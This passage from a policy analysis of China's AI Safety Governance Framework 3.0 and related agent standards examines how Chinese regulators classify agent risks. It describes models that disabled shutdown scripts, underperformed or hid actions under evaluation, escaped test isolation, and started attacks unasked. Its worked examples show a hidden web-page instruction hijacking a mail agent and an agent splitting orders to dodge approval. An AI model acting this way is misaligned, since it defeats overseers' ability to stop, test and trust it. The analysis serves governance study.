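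The official English table of contents uses two names for the third class of risks, which may confuse English readers. The class is called "secondary" risks in the chapter on classification and "derivative" risks in the chapter on countermeasures, but the Chinese word is 衍生 in both.

Agents and the models inside them appear in all three of the framework's risk classes. The category with "agent" in its title contains only part of what TC260 has written about agents. Another part deals more directly with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.

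### Models that break rules

The last of the four model risks in the inherent class, 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour departs from expectations"), concerns misalignment. TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

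Both this version and the 2024 one describe models acquiring resources, but in this one a model needs no self-awareness or desire for power to do so. It takes a forbidden route because that route helps it complete its task. Safety researchers call this instrumental behaviour, and it is much easier to test for. A laboratory can give a model a task, put a permission barrier in the way and record whether the model tries to get around it.

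A text box headed 非预期自主行为风险 ("risks of unintended autonomous behaviour") then describes incidents that TC260 attributes to industry reports, without naming a company or a model. When a user told them to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better evaluation. The box also mentions models that tried to raise their test scores by exploiting gaps in their environment to escape isolation and break into real outside systems. This appears to be the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

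TC260 draws three concerns from these incidents: whether people can control a model's operation, whether they can interrupt it, and whether safety evaluations work. In the first, TC260 uses *kekong* in the engineering sense. The OpenClaw alerts called for circuit breakers but did not address the possibility that an agent might disable one, which TC260 says some models have done.

The box gives no rates or test conditions, so readers cannot tell how often a model resisted shutdown. But TC260 limits its claims about shutdown and evaluation to 个别模型 ("individual models"), which suggests that it does not regard such behaviour as normal.

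The framework lists one likely cause of this behaviour separately, two entries earlier, under unreliable safety mechanisms. There, TC260 explains that a model may not properly internalise safety rules if it gets too little safety alignment during training. It adds that closed models are hard for outsiders to audit, while users can remove the protections from open models and developers cannot repair every copy. Anyone can build an agent on a downloaded model, and later safety fixes may never reach that agent.

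TC260 dropped deception when it began turning its 2024 technical guidance into a national standard. Deception is now back, in more detail and with reported cases, but again in a voluntary document.

### The four agent risks

TC260 lists agent risks first in the application class and divides them by part of the agent: its permissions, the reasoning it uses to plan, its tools and its memory.

Poor management of an agent's identity or permissions may let someone steal its credentials or impersonate it, or may give the agent more authority than its job requires. In each case the agent can call tools it should not use, carry out sensitive operations or open restricted data. OpenClaw's default access to every file in a user's account is an example of what TC260 means by excessive authority.

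TC260 says problems in reasoning and planning can come from limits in the agent's design, a change in its environment or malicious interference. The agent may misunderstand its user's intent, stray from the path it should follow or have its goal hijacked. The misread instructions that CNCERT warned about and the "intent drift" that Deng and colleagues described both fit this category.

When an agent calls tools, an attacker may take over a tool, poison it or corrupt the data it returns. Tools can also become overloaded. A malicious OpenClaw skill fits this description, but TC260 also lists defective skills and plugins as a software component weakness in the inherent class. The tool-calling entry covers what happens when the agent uses the skill, and the inherent entry covers the skill itself.

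Memory is the last of the four categories. An agent may keep information it should have discarded, or its memories may become distorted. An attacker may also plant false memories or steal real ones. These problems lead to bad decisions or leaks of sensitive data. The false rule that Deng and colleagues planted in OpenClaw belongs in this category.

TC260 gives 14 examples of agent risks under the four headings. About eight, such as credential theft and tool poisoning, normally require an attacker, and the rest are mostly errors or bad settings. None is deception, concealment or resistance to shutdown. TC260 classes those as flaws of the model, although they would do the most damage in agents. As a result, the agent category on its own describes much the same risks as CNCERT's alert.

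Under the next category, embodied AI, TC260 warns that 单体失控 ("loss of control of a single unit") among warehouse robots or connected vehicles can spread into a chain of accidents. This use of *shikong* (失控) can cover an ordinary malfunction, so even within this document the term does not always have the strong meaning it has in the principle on human control.

### Agents that start attacks

A third category in the application class covers cybersecurity threats, and TC260 separates attacks that a person orders from attacks that an agent starts. When a person orders the attack, AI lowers the skill they need, because they can launch a complex operation using ordinary language. Defenders fall behind if they rely on fixed rules and samples of known malicious code.

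The entry on 自主化网络攻击威胁 ("threats of autonomous cyberattacks") describes an agent that, while pursuing a 正当的任务目标 ("legitimate task objective"), oversteps the rules, forms an intention to attack without anyone asking it to, and carries out the attack. TC260 writes that in serious cases this could cause a large-scale security incident with no warning. There would be no warning because security teams watch for hostile people and suspicious orders, and an attack that grew out of a legitimate task would involve neither.

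The second text box explains how faulty reasoning turns into an attack. Models have become much better at working with code and planning long tasks, and developers then give agents access to networks, programs and files. Abnormal reasoning can become a real operation if behavioural limits, workspace isolation and live monitoring are all inadequate.

TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks in research and tests, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. Only breaking out without permission is direct evidence for the entry that the box accompanies, because it shows what a model may do unasked, while a simulated attack shows what it can do on request.

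### Escape from human control and self-improvement

TC260 introduces the derivative class by listing the pressures that AI puts on society, then adds that AI "may even escape human control" (甚至可能出现脱离人类控制). The word "even" presents escape as the most extreme of these social effects. TC260 groups escape with changes in culture and ethics, and puts the rule-breaking and deception through which an escape would probably begin in a different class.

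The derivative class is also the shortest, at about two pages of the Chinese text compared with six for application risks. Its technical countermeasures take up about one page. Page counts are a crude measure of concern, and it is harder to write instructions for dealing with escape than with a stolen password. Still, the framework gives companies far more guidance on permissions and tools than on derivative risks.

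In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a 自加速态势 ("self-accelerating trend"), in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps build a better system, which then helps build the next one, so progress can speed up without more human effort. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

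In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the passage as evidence that Beijing acknowledges such risks, and argues that the United States and China should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly. The passage supports the claim about Beijing better than it supports these recommendations. TC260 treats self-improvement as already visible rather than speculative, but its preface calls for watchfulness and does not propose a slowdown.

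Foreign coverage also linked the framework to American warnings. On the day the framework was released, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers' fears of human extinction had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for "some of the same risks". The word "some" is accurate, because TC260 shares the concern about models that evade control but in 2026 approached it mainly through incidents that had already happened.

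### One deleted mailbox, six headings

Suppose an employee asks an office agent to read a supplier's web page and file the related emails. An attacker has hidden text in the page telling the agent to delete all mail, and the agent does so. TC260's headings cover nearly every step of this example, though the example is not from TC260.

| What happens | Heading in version 3.0 | Class |
|---|---|---|
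| The attacker plants the order in the web page | Data poisoning, which includes tampering with web sources | Inherent |
| The agent's browser returns the altered page | Tool invocation: corrupted data from a tool | Application |
| The model takes the order for an instruction | Injection attack | Inherent |
| The agent drops the filing job and plans a deletion | Reasoning and planning: goal hijacking | Application |
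| The agent's account can delete everything without approval | Identity and permissions: excessive authority | Application |
| The agent stores the order and deletes new mail the next day | Memory: a planted memory | Application |

Goal hijacking is the best single description of the order to delete mail. Injection fits less well, though it seems the more obvious choice, because TC260 describes the danger of inserted instructions mainly as a model getting past its guardrails and producing illegal information. That definition suits a chatbot, but here the harm lies entirely in what the agent does, and it says nothing illegal.

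Classifying the incident under several headings is useful here because each heading points to a different fix. The company can revoke the agent's permission to delete in bulk even if the model's developer never finds a reliable defence against hidden instructions.

The example also shows where misalignment starts. In the poisoned-page version, the agent follows the wrong person's order, and its developer would say it was deceived. In a version without an attacker, the employee asks the agent to bring the mailbox under its storage limit, and the agent deletes everything because it has misunderstood which messages matter. That is still a planning error. If it understands which messages matter but switches off the approval step because approval would slow it down, the case moves to the inherent class as behaviour that departs from expectations. If it has no access and breaks into the mail server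 to finish the job, the case becomes an autonomous cyberattack. The employee sees an empty mailbox every time, so classifying the case requires a record of what the agent did and, ideally, of how it reasoned.

### Grading and managing the risks

Classes describe where a risk comes from, and grades describe how much it matters. According to a CCTV report in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), version 3.0 puts more weight than its predecessors on grading and on fitting measures to the grade. Its first appendix deals with the principles of grading, and the framework's second principle gives the order of work:

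1. Follow how AI is developing and sort the risks into inherent, application and derivative.
2. Grade them by the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use.
3. Match the measures to the grade.
4. Keep monitoring and adjust the measures as the technology changes.

An agent can rank high on one of the three dimensions in the second step and low on another. One that sorts a single person's newsletters would rank low on setting and scale, however capable its model is. In a hospital's mail system, the same agent would get a higher grade for its setting because doctors act on the messages it handles. If a phone maker installed it on 50 million handsets, its scale would also raise the grade, because one bad update could empty mailboxes on all of them at once. On the third dimension, level of intelligence, a more capable agent makes fewer foolish mistakes,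 but it can also carry out longer plans without help and find more ways round a barrier, which is the behaviour TC260 describes in its first text box.

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an English version of Wen's interview, gives the reasoning behind grading. Wen wants the strength of safety measures to depend on the specific risks that appear as a product develops, rather than on a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This spares low-risk products from heavy controls, which suits a committee that calls innovation its first priority. However, a product that is graded incorrectly will get the wrong level of protection.

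Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, told CCTV how the grade would be checked: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. He also wants tests to change as models do. That would help if a developer had trained a model on an old test, but it would help less if the model could tell whenever it was being tested.

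The second appendix, "Agentic AI risk management framework", is about nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length of the appendix on grading. Agents are the only type of AI system with their own appendix. The appendix complements a chapter of guidance that TC260 organizes by stage, from developing a model, to building and running an application, to using it.

In the mailbox case, that order divides the work among four groups. The model's developer would train it to resist hidden instructions and test it against them. The company that builds the agent would decide whether it can delete mail at all. The agent's operators would watch for sudden mass deletions and stop them, and the employee would decide which mailbox to connect. Failures are likely where one group assumes that another has handled the problem, such as when an office leaves the delete permission on because it relies on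 the model to resist injection.

TC260's earlier report on agent standards gives some idea of what the committee means by managing an agent. According to AI Safety in China, the report included "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints", which limit what an agent may do and how far it may go without a person, and "system intervention mechanisms", which allow people to step in. The newsletter took these as a sign of some concern about losing human control. They would also help with ordinary errors, so they do not prove that the drafters had misalignment in mind. However, an intervention mechanism that only has to stop an agent that is making errors can be much simpler than one that has to stop an agent working against it.

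### Does the classification clarify misalignment or hide it?

Version 3.0 covers, in at least five places, behaviour that a Western safety researcher might call misalignment or its result: insufficient alignment in training, behaviour that departs from expectations, agents' plans going astray, autonomous cyberattacks and escape from human control. This separation helps companies divide up the work, which a single "misalignment" heading would not. The model's developer handles training, whoever deploys the agent handles permissions, and security teams deal with attacks. No company can handle escape from human control alone.

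The division is less helpful for understanding how the behaviours are connected. The two text boxes describe the same kind of event under different classes. In the first, under inherent risks, a model breaks out of isolation and into a real system to improve its test score. In the second, under application risks, models break out of test environments and connect to outside networks. TC260 gives nearly the same cause for both, which is that a system crosses a boundary because doing so serves its task. A regulator counting incidents by class might count such an event twice, or the office handling each class might leave it to the other.

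*Shikong* (loss of control) is split in a similar way. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition of loss of control over AI in Chinese literature. It proposed two dimensions: a thing stops operating according to set rules or human will, and people lose the ability to manage it. Version 3.0 classifies the first as an inherent risk and the second as a derivative one. However, the first can lead to the second, and the shutdown cases in the text box belong to both categories because the model disobeyed and the person's means of stopping it failed.

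More seriously, the separation can weaken the grading. Grades and checks depend on tests, and TC260 warns that a model may deceive its testers and hide its abilities. An agent that does so will receive a lower grade for intelligence and, if controls match grades, weaker controls. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC technical centre that worked on the framework, told CCTV that China needs better routine testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, according to 央广网. He did not mention models that behave differently under test. A television interview does not set out a full programme of work, but the omission is consistent with the framework, which lists deception as one of 17 inherent risks, at the same level as poor labelling of training data.

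On balance, the classes make it clear who should act but make it harder to see how one failure leads to another. TC260 could fix much of this problem by accounting for deception in every grade and every test, regardless of its class.

The same classes affect how outsiders interpret what China's leaders say. Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference included what DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. The forum doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. It finds one possible sign of such a worry in Xi's phrase 内生和衍生风险, "inherent and secondary risks", since "inherent risks" could refer to flaws in a model's design.

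Those are TC260's names for its first and third classes, so Xi or his speechwriters may simply have borrowed the official vocabulary. The inherent class includes models that deceive their evaluators, but also biased algorithms, unlabelled data, faulty chips and the danger that foreign states will cut off supplies, so someone who speaks of "inherent risks" could mean any of these.

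## What do Chinese rules and standards require of agents?

TC260's framework describes the risks of agents. Other documents address what companies must do about them, but almost all are policy, advice or voluntary standards. General laws also apply, so a company whose agent leaks customers' details may break the Personal Information Protection Law even though that law never mentions agents. The first binding national standard for agents is due around the end of 2027.

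A useful way to test these documents is to apply them to an ordinary purchase. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 20 desk chairs for no more than 20,000 yuan (about $2,800). The agent searches suppliers' websites, bargains with a supplier's own sales agent, places the order and pays from the company's account.

### The policy of 8 May 2026

The CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has 38 numbered measures.

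The Opinions define an agent by five abilities, from perception to execution, but set no threshold for any of them. The chair-buying agent clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that searches the web and remembers last week's conversation does. Participants at a TC260 meeting a month before the Opinions were issued had objected that "intelligent agent" was too unclear a term for a binding standard, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*, a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards. TC260 still used the same five abilities in its July guide.

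The most specific safety measure concerns who decides. It divides decisions into three levels:

1. Decisions that only the user may make.
2. Decisions that the agent may make once the user has authorised them.
3. Decisions that the agent may make on its own.

Even at the third level, users keep the final say and the right to know what the agent has done, and the agent may not go beyond what they authorised. However, the Opinions do not assign particular decisions to levels. The office manager might let the agent choose which websites to search, authorise it to order within the budget, and decide on any budget increase herself. Another company could let the agent raise the budget by 10 per cent and still claim to follow the policy. Geopolitechs lists paying, deleting files and approving loans among the decisions that regulators may have to classify.

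A final say over an autonomous decision is useful only while someone can still reverse it. The manager can probably cancel an order for standard chairs, but she may never recover a bank transfer to a fraudster. A company applying the three levels should therefore consider how easily it could undo each action, as well as how much it costs.

### Sensitive sectors

The Opinions also divide agents by where people use them. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the relevant regulator are to decide which uses are permissible. They can then require filings, tests and product recalls. Everyday entertainment and office work are regulated more lightly, mostly through self-assessment, reporting and rules set by platforms and industry groups. Using an agent to buy desk chairs would probably count as office work, but using it to buy medicines for a hospital might not.

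The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. The best clue is a separate measure that supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. The inclusion of media suggests that "sensitive" covers political risk as well as physical danger. Geopolitechs plausibly predicts that finance, energy, government services and the courts will also face strict requirements.

Shenzhen's intermediate court has already helped write guidance on judicial agents. Meng and Liu (2026) drafted the text, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* ("Guide to the use of agent technology in the judicial field"), for a group that included the court and Tsinghua University. They see a use for agents in serving documents, entering information and answering simple queries, but want them to stay in an assisting role because otherwise judges' core powers could become 空心化 ("hollowed out"). The Opinions, from the same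 month, also describe judicial agents as assistants, but the tasks they list include reviewing evidence, which is much closer to judging than serving documents is.

Filing may spread beyond the sensitive sectors. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* ("Allocating cybersecurity duties reasonably in the use of agents"), the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2026) quotes a new national plan for digital development that calls for better "evaluation and filing" of agents, without limiting this to particular sectors. Zhao argues that agent security is not a private matter for each company and its users. He reasons that agents can scan for weaknesses and try passwords nonstop while defenders still rely on human labour, so one company's failure can affect a whole supply chain. He also notes that duties are hard to assign permanently while the technology and the division of work between companies are still changing.

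### What force the Opinions have

Like other policy opinions, the document carries no penalties of its own. It also sets no start date for companies' duties. Under many of the measures, officials are to "explore", "study" or "encourage" something. The passage on filing and recalls refers to existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator would have to rely on one of those to fine the maker of the chair-buying agent.

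The measures on humanlike services, which would not apply to an agent that only buys chairs, took effect on 15 July 2026, according to AI Safety in China. Some accounts give that date for the Opinions, apparently confusing the two documents.

### Promotion and restraint

Ten of the 38 measures are listed under security. Nineteen describe where to use agents, from power grids to childcare, and the other nine cover technology, standards and the industry's growth. The three bodies want agents to improve online shopping and bill payment, and want to explore agents that manage tenders and bids from start to finish. They also propose agent software stores, competitions to attract developers and closer work with open-source chips and operating systems.

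The Opinions also present agents as a tool the authorities can use to influence what people read. One measure encourages online platforms and publishers to develop agents for content moderation and "public opinion guidance". Another calls for agents themselves to follow mainstream social values.

Geopolitechs describes China's approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". That fits office agents well but is less accurate for sensitive sectors, where regulators are supposed to decide which uses are allowed before agents are deployed.

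One reason for this confidence, according to the same article, is that many Chinese experts think stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and shutdown mechanisms. This is a serious argument. If an agent's bank card has a 20,000-yuan limit, for example, the bank will refuse a larger payment whatever the agent has concluded. The argument is weaker if the agent can obtain a second card, and TC260 acknowledged in Framework 3.0, four months after the Opinions, that models may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation.

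### The binding standard in preparation

On 27 June 2026 the national standards body, 国家标准委 (2026), ordered a mandatory standard on basic security requirements for agents, to be finished within 18 months. The CAC is in charge, with TC260 as the technical committee and China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and CNCERT as drafters. The notice lists the agent standard first among 29 projects, which also cover heated cigarettes, woodworking saws and electric wheelchairs. China normally regulates products through mandatory standards, so this one doesn't mean that the government sees agents as a unique danger.

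The standard will focus on products and services for the public and provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) ("World's first mandatory national standard on agent security formally approved as a project"). It would probably cover a commercial chair-buying agent, but might not cover one that a company built only for its own staff.

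After the TC260 meeting in spring, SESEC reported that the planned contents cover an agent's identity, its access to system permissions and tools, its use of data, and protection against harmful inputs and outputs. Developers and operators would also have to provide for human intervention in high-risk operations, keep logs, monitor the agent, block abnormal behaviour and allow emergency shutdown. Some participants worried that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hinder innovation.

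A stop button could meet the "emergency shutdown" wording even if it worked only while the agent was behaving normally. Given the shutdown cases that TC260 has since described, a useful test would give the agent a reason and an opportunity to interfere with the button. The drafters have about a year left to decide whether to include such a test.

### Eleven threats and eight standards

TC260 had set out a wider programme in a 90-page report in spring 2026. AI Safety in China explains that the report divides an agent into perception, planning, memory and action, and lists 11 security threats across them, each with countermeasures. In the chair purchase, a forged product page would distort the agent's perception, and a mistaken belief that the company wants stools would lead to a bad plan. A false note about a "preferred supplier" would corrupt its memory, and paying twice would be a failure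 of action.

The report also proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Their topics include testing, connections between agents, groups of agents working together, and a way to classify agent applications by security. The newsletter expects a basic security framework to come first because it heads the list. This order makes sense, since testers need an agreed list of what to test for.

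TC260 has an earlier standard to draw on. In October 2025, before OpenClaw's first release, the China Software Industry Association published *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a standard on the security of agents' actions. It is a group standard, meaning that an association wrote it and companies can choose whether to adopt it.

A separate TC260 proposal deals with the data an agent handles. SESEC lists four ideas in it, which are easier to follow with the chairs:

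- The system checks the agent's authority each time it retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to long-term memory. Permission to read the furniture budget on Monday doesn't give it permission to copy that budget into its memory.
- The agent passes on as little context as possible. The supplier's agent needs the delivery address and the number of chairs, and should not see the manager's messages about how much she is willing to pay.
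- Protection follows the data into summaries and other derived forms. If some chairs are going to employees' homes, a summary of their addresses remains personal data.
- High-impact uses, such as critical infrastructure and state bodies, need stronger controls, including approval by two people where necessary.

The second idea matters for purchasing even without theft, because a buyer's agent that reveals its maximum price has probably lost the negotiation.

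### The deployment guide, stage by stage

TC260's most practical document is its guide to deploying and using agents. The committee published a draft on 31 March, took comments until 15 April and issued the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. The draft covered only "openclaw-type" agents, according to its title in Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*, but the final guide covers agents in general.

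Practice guides such as the July one on AI agents only offer guidance, as TC260 explains in the preface to another in the series, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026) ("Security guidelines for AI applications: general principles"). MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the July guide "requires" agents to be assessed before use. The guide does help people follow binding laws. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from an American technology trade association, lists the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information among them.

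In August, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (私隱專員公署) adapted the guide for its *人工智能(AI)：個人資料保障模範框架* (2026), a framework for protecting personal data. The resulting checklist keeps five stages from the guide and adds points from Hong Kong's privacy law. The table shows selected items from the checklist, applied to the chairs.

| Stage | Advice in the Hong Kong checklist | The chair-buying agent |
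|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Choose an agent with built-in safeguards; check recent news about the project | The company rejects a product whose developer has ignored a reported flaw |
| Preparation | Download from an official source; check that nobody has altered the files; choose a suitable model; train staff | The manager learns what the agent can do before she gives it a budget |
| Deployment | Avoid one-click scripts of unknown origin; give the agent as few permissions as possible; keep logs; define high-risk operations in advance | The agent can read suppliers' catalogues but not staff files, and the company lists payment as high-risk |
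| Use | Recheck settings; read through long-term memory; make backups; withdraw permissions when they are no longer needed | Someone finds and removes a false note about a preferred supplier |
| Suspension | Stop the agent; save the data the company needs; clean up the system | The company removes the stored payment password before it uninstalls the software |

Suspension is easy to overlook, but an unused agent may still hold a working password, and nobody is likely to notice if a thief uses it. MLex adds that companies should securely erase all of a retired agent's data.

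Backups and memory checks also go further than the advice CNCERT gave in March. A backup can restore a file the agent deleted by mistake, which a log cannot. Reading the agent's memory is a reasonable way to find planted instructions, as long as they look suspicious. A note that one supplier "delivers quickly" could be a useful fact or something an attacker planted, and the person checking would have to look at past deliveries to find out.

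Defining high-risk operations in advance, as advised, works only as well as the company can predict them. Payment is an obvious one, but a company could overlook accepting a supplier's terms and conditions, even though one click might commit it to yearly purchases.

The Hong Kong commissioner also says that an organisation that uses an agent to handle personal data remains responsible under the city's privacy law, because the agent is not a legal entity. The commissioner wants a person to keep final control of decisions that could significantly affect individuals, such as permanently deleting personal data or sending it to a third party.

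### How an agent's digital identity works

The deployment guide mostly concerns one agent and its user, but when the chair-buying agent bargains with another agent, it also has to decide whether to trust that agent.

China's market regulator published its first national standards on connecting agents on 26 June. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that their seven parts range from overall architecture to identity codes and tool use. State television said the aim was a single system for managing all agents' identities, and expected shared components to cut development costs, so the standards serve industrial policy as well as security. The Opinions refer only to promoting such standards, which suggests that companies can choose whether to use them.

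It is less clear who will issue the identities, because the Opinions call for "exploring" registration platforms without naming an operator, and Cao does not name one either. The platforms would manage digital identities, help agents find one another and publish each agent's claimed capabilities. They would also hold information about each agent's developer, interface and compliance certificates.

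An agent registry would probably work like most digital identity systems. The registry's operator checks who is behind the agent, then issues a code linked to a secret cryptographic key. The sales agent uses the key to sign its offer of 20 chairs. The buyer's agent checks the signature and looks up the code. This confirms that the offer came from the holder of the key and that the registry links the key to, say, a furniture company in Foshan. If anyone altered the price on the way, the signature check fails.

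The check helps against impostors and gives the buyer somebody to complain to. But it does not show that the chairs exist or that the sales agent is behaving as its developer intended. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction keeps the same code and key, so its signature remains valid. The identity alone also does not prove that the office manager authorised this order. Proving that requires a separate record of what she allowed, for how long and up to what amount.

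Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, raised this problem at a security conference, according to Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) ("Building a firm line of defence for the development of agents"). He warned that trust based on identity may fail because agents now operate inside systems much as people do. He also said it is unsettled who is responsible when an agent signs a contract or makes a trade on its own, and how the law should treat an agent that exceeds its authority. Even if a registry identified the parties to a bad chair contract, a court would still have to decide whether the contract binds the buyer.

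A TC260 draft on interaction security covers the conversation between the two agents. The committee consulted on it for only two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert lists online shopping platforms, cloud companies, telecoms providers and AI developers among those the draft concerns. The draft is another practice guide, so it would be advisory even though its title contains the word "requirements".

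Agents can also harm one another without an attacker. The Hong Kong commissioner describes how inaccurate personal data, perhaps invented by a model, can pass from agent to agent. A similar error could spread in the chair purchase even though every agent has a valid identity. The sales agent might invent a delivery date, which the buyer's agent accepts, and a third agent then books workers to assemble the chairs.

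Rules and standards for how agents connect to other systems are still being developed. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) ("AI agent standards approved as projects, as safety governance moves from models to interface protocols") reports that MIIT has proposed industry standards on agent interfaces and on the secure use of the Model Context Protocol, a common method for connecting models to outside tools. People's Daily Online's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports that twenty organisations launched a voluntary pact on agents in November. An association under the American Linux Foundation is also working on identity and authorisation.

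### Five security grades and an ideological review

Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency, and CAICT released a grading scheme for assistant agents on 10 June. Xinhuanet's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026), its announcement of the scheme, gives the five levels:

| Level | Name | Security the agent should have |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic | Minimum compliance and basic protection |
| L2 | Advanced | Protection against ordinary risks, plus auditing |
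| L3 | Autonomous | Protection throughout the agent's life, against medium and fairly serious risks |
| L4 | Collaborative | Protection when agents work across devices, systems and organisations |
| L5 | Self-governing | Layered defences against advanced attackers who persist over a long period |

The grades could easily confuse a buyer because their names suggest how independent an agent is, but the levels describe how well protected it is. A high grade in this scheme is therefore a recommendation, while a high grade under Framework 3.0 means that a system is riskier and needs stronger controls.

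The scheme sets requirements for each step of an agent's operation, from receiving information to working with other agents. Assessors examine documents and settings and also try to break in, so a product can't earn a grade on paperwork alone. This makes the scheme more informative than a company's own promise, but it is a voluntary guide from two institutions with an interest in its adoption.

Some uses have extra requirements. In financial services, a person must review operations involving money, and the provider must be able to trace each transaction. Medical advice from an agent must not replace a licensed doctor. Agents used in government must keep data within their own domain, use a unified identity check, and undergo an ideological security review (意识形态安全审核) along with human review.

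The ideological review shows how broad the meaning of *anquan* (安全) can be. If a government office used the chair-buying agent, the finance rules would point to a check on the payment, but an ideological review would look for political problems in the agent's content and could pass a mistaken order for 2,000 chairs. The scheme also lists 价值观对齐 ("value alignment") under content security, where it concerns whether the agent's answers fit approved values. A Western safety researcher might take the phrase to mean making a model pursue the goals its developers intended.

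Xinhuanet recommends a "trusted knowledge base" to prevent false or unsuitable answers, and names Xinhua's own news archive as a source. Reliable reference material can reduce factual errors, but the recommendation is also marketing, because Xinhuanet helped write the scheme and plans to promote its own products alongside it.

### Fang Binxing's constraint from outside

Many of these requirements work only if the agent follows its instructions or its developer has trained it well. Fang Binxing, a computer scientist best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, has argued for a constraint outside the agent. Broadly, a separate mechanism that the agent cannot change would monitor its behaviour and restrict or stop it when it crosses a limit.

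In the chair example, such a mechanism could check the agent's payments before they reach the company's bank. It would compare the amount and recipient of each payment with the manager's limits, and block a forbidden payment whether the agent had misread the price, obeyed an attacker or decided to ignore the budget. The main attraction is that nobody has to work out the agent's reasons before stopping it.

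However, the mechanism has to control every route to the money. A limit on the bank account is useless if the agent can also pay through a shopping app with a stored card. The mechanism also has to detect bad actions. A payment above 20,000 yuan is easy to detect, but a poor choice of supplier is much harder and might require a second AI system with weaknesses of its own.

### Which failures would the requirements catch?

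Suppose the company adopts all of this, including the drafts, and adds its own rule that the manager must approve any order above 10,000 yuan.

| What goes wrong | Main protection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the price and tries to pay 200,000 yuan | Spending limit and human approval | Stopped before payment |
| An impostor poses as the supplier's agent | Digital identity | Stopped, unless the impostor stole a real key or registered a shell company |
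| A malicious skill tries to steal the payment password | Skill checks and limited permissions | Often stopped |
| The agent tells the seller its maximum price | Limits on the context it passes on | Stopped if the system recognises the price as private |
| Hidden text on a website steers the agent to chairs at 980 yuan when equally good ones cost 700 | Input filtering and human approval | Probably missed if the filter fails |
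| The agent splits the purchase into two orders of 9,800 yuan to avoid approval | Logs and monitoring | Probably found only after payment, if at all |

The first four failures leave something a program or person can check, such as a wrong amount or an invalid signature. The last two are harder to detect because each visible action is permissible. At 980 yuan each, the 20 chairs cost 19,600 yuan, which is within the budget. The manager sees an ordinary order from a registered supplier and has no reason to compare prices herself, because she gave that job to the agent.

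Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. The Hong Kong commissioner recommends it partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But a manager who approves 30 of an agent's orders a day is likely to develop that bias. She would make better decisions about a chair order, for example, if the approval screen showed the cheapest comparable chair and why the agent rejected it.

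The split order is closest to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it interprets the request correctly, but it keeps each order under the threshold because approval delays the delivery. The company can prevent this particular workaround by adding up all orders for the same item within a week, but only if somebody anticipates it.

The log will show two orders, but it may not show why there were two. The Hong Kong commissioner suggests recording the agent's reasons along with its actions. If the agent writes those reasons itself, it could record that the chairs were for two different rooms. An investigator would need evidence from outside the agent to check this, such as the manager's original request for 20 chairs.

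## How do Chinese researchers measure loss of control?

TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script or hid their abilities, but it gives no rates. Several Chinese laboratories have tried to quantify such behaviour and other behaviour that might lead to loss of control, such as lying to an evaluator or starting extra copies of a program. They can't measure permanent loss of control because nobody has yet seen it happen.

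A test of this kind can measure a system's ability to do something when somebody asks for it or the task calls for it. It can also measure the system's tendency to do it when nobody has asked and it could finish the job another way, which a system may lack even if it has the ability.

A model's abilities are easier to test than its tendencies. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen uses the term "inability argument" for the reasoning that a model can't cause a harm if it can't perform the necessary steps. METR, an American evaluation group, relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what it would need to copy itself and survive on its own. The argument weakens as models improve. Once a model has the ability, safety depends on its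 tendencies and on the barriers around it.

### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

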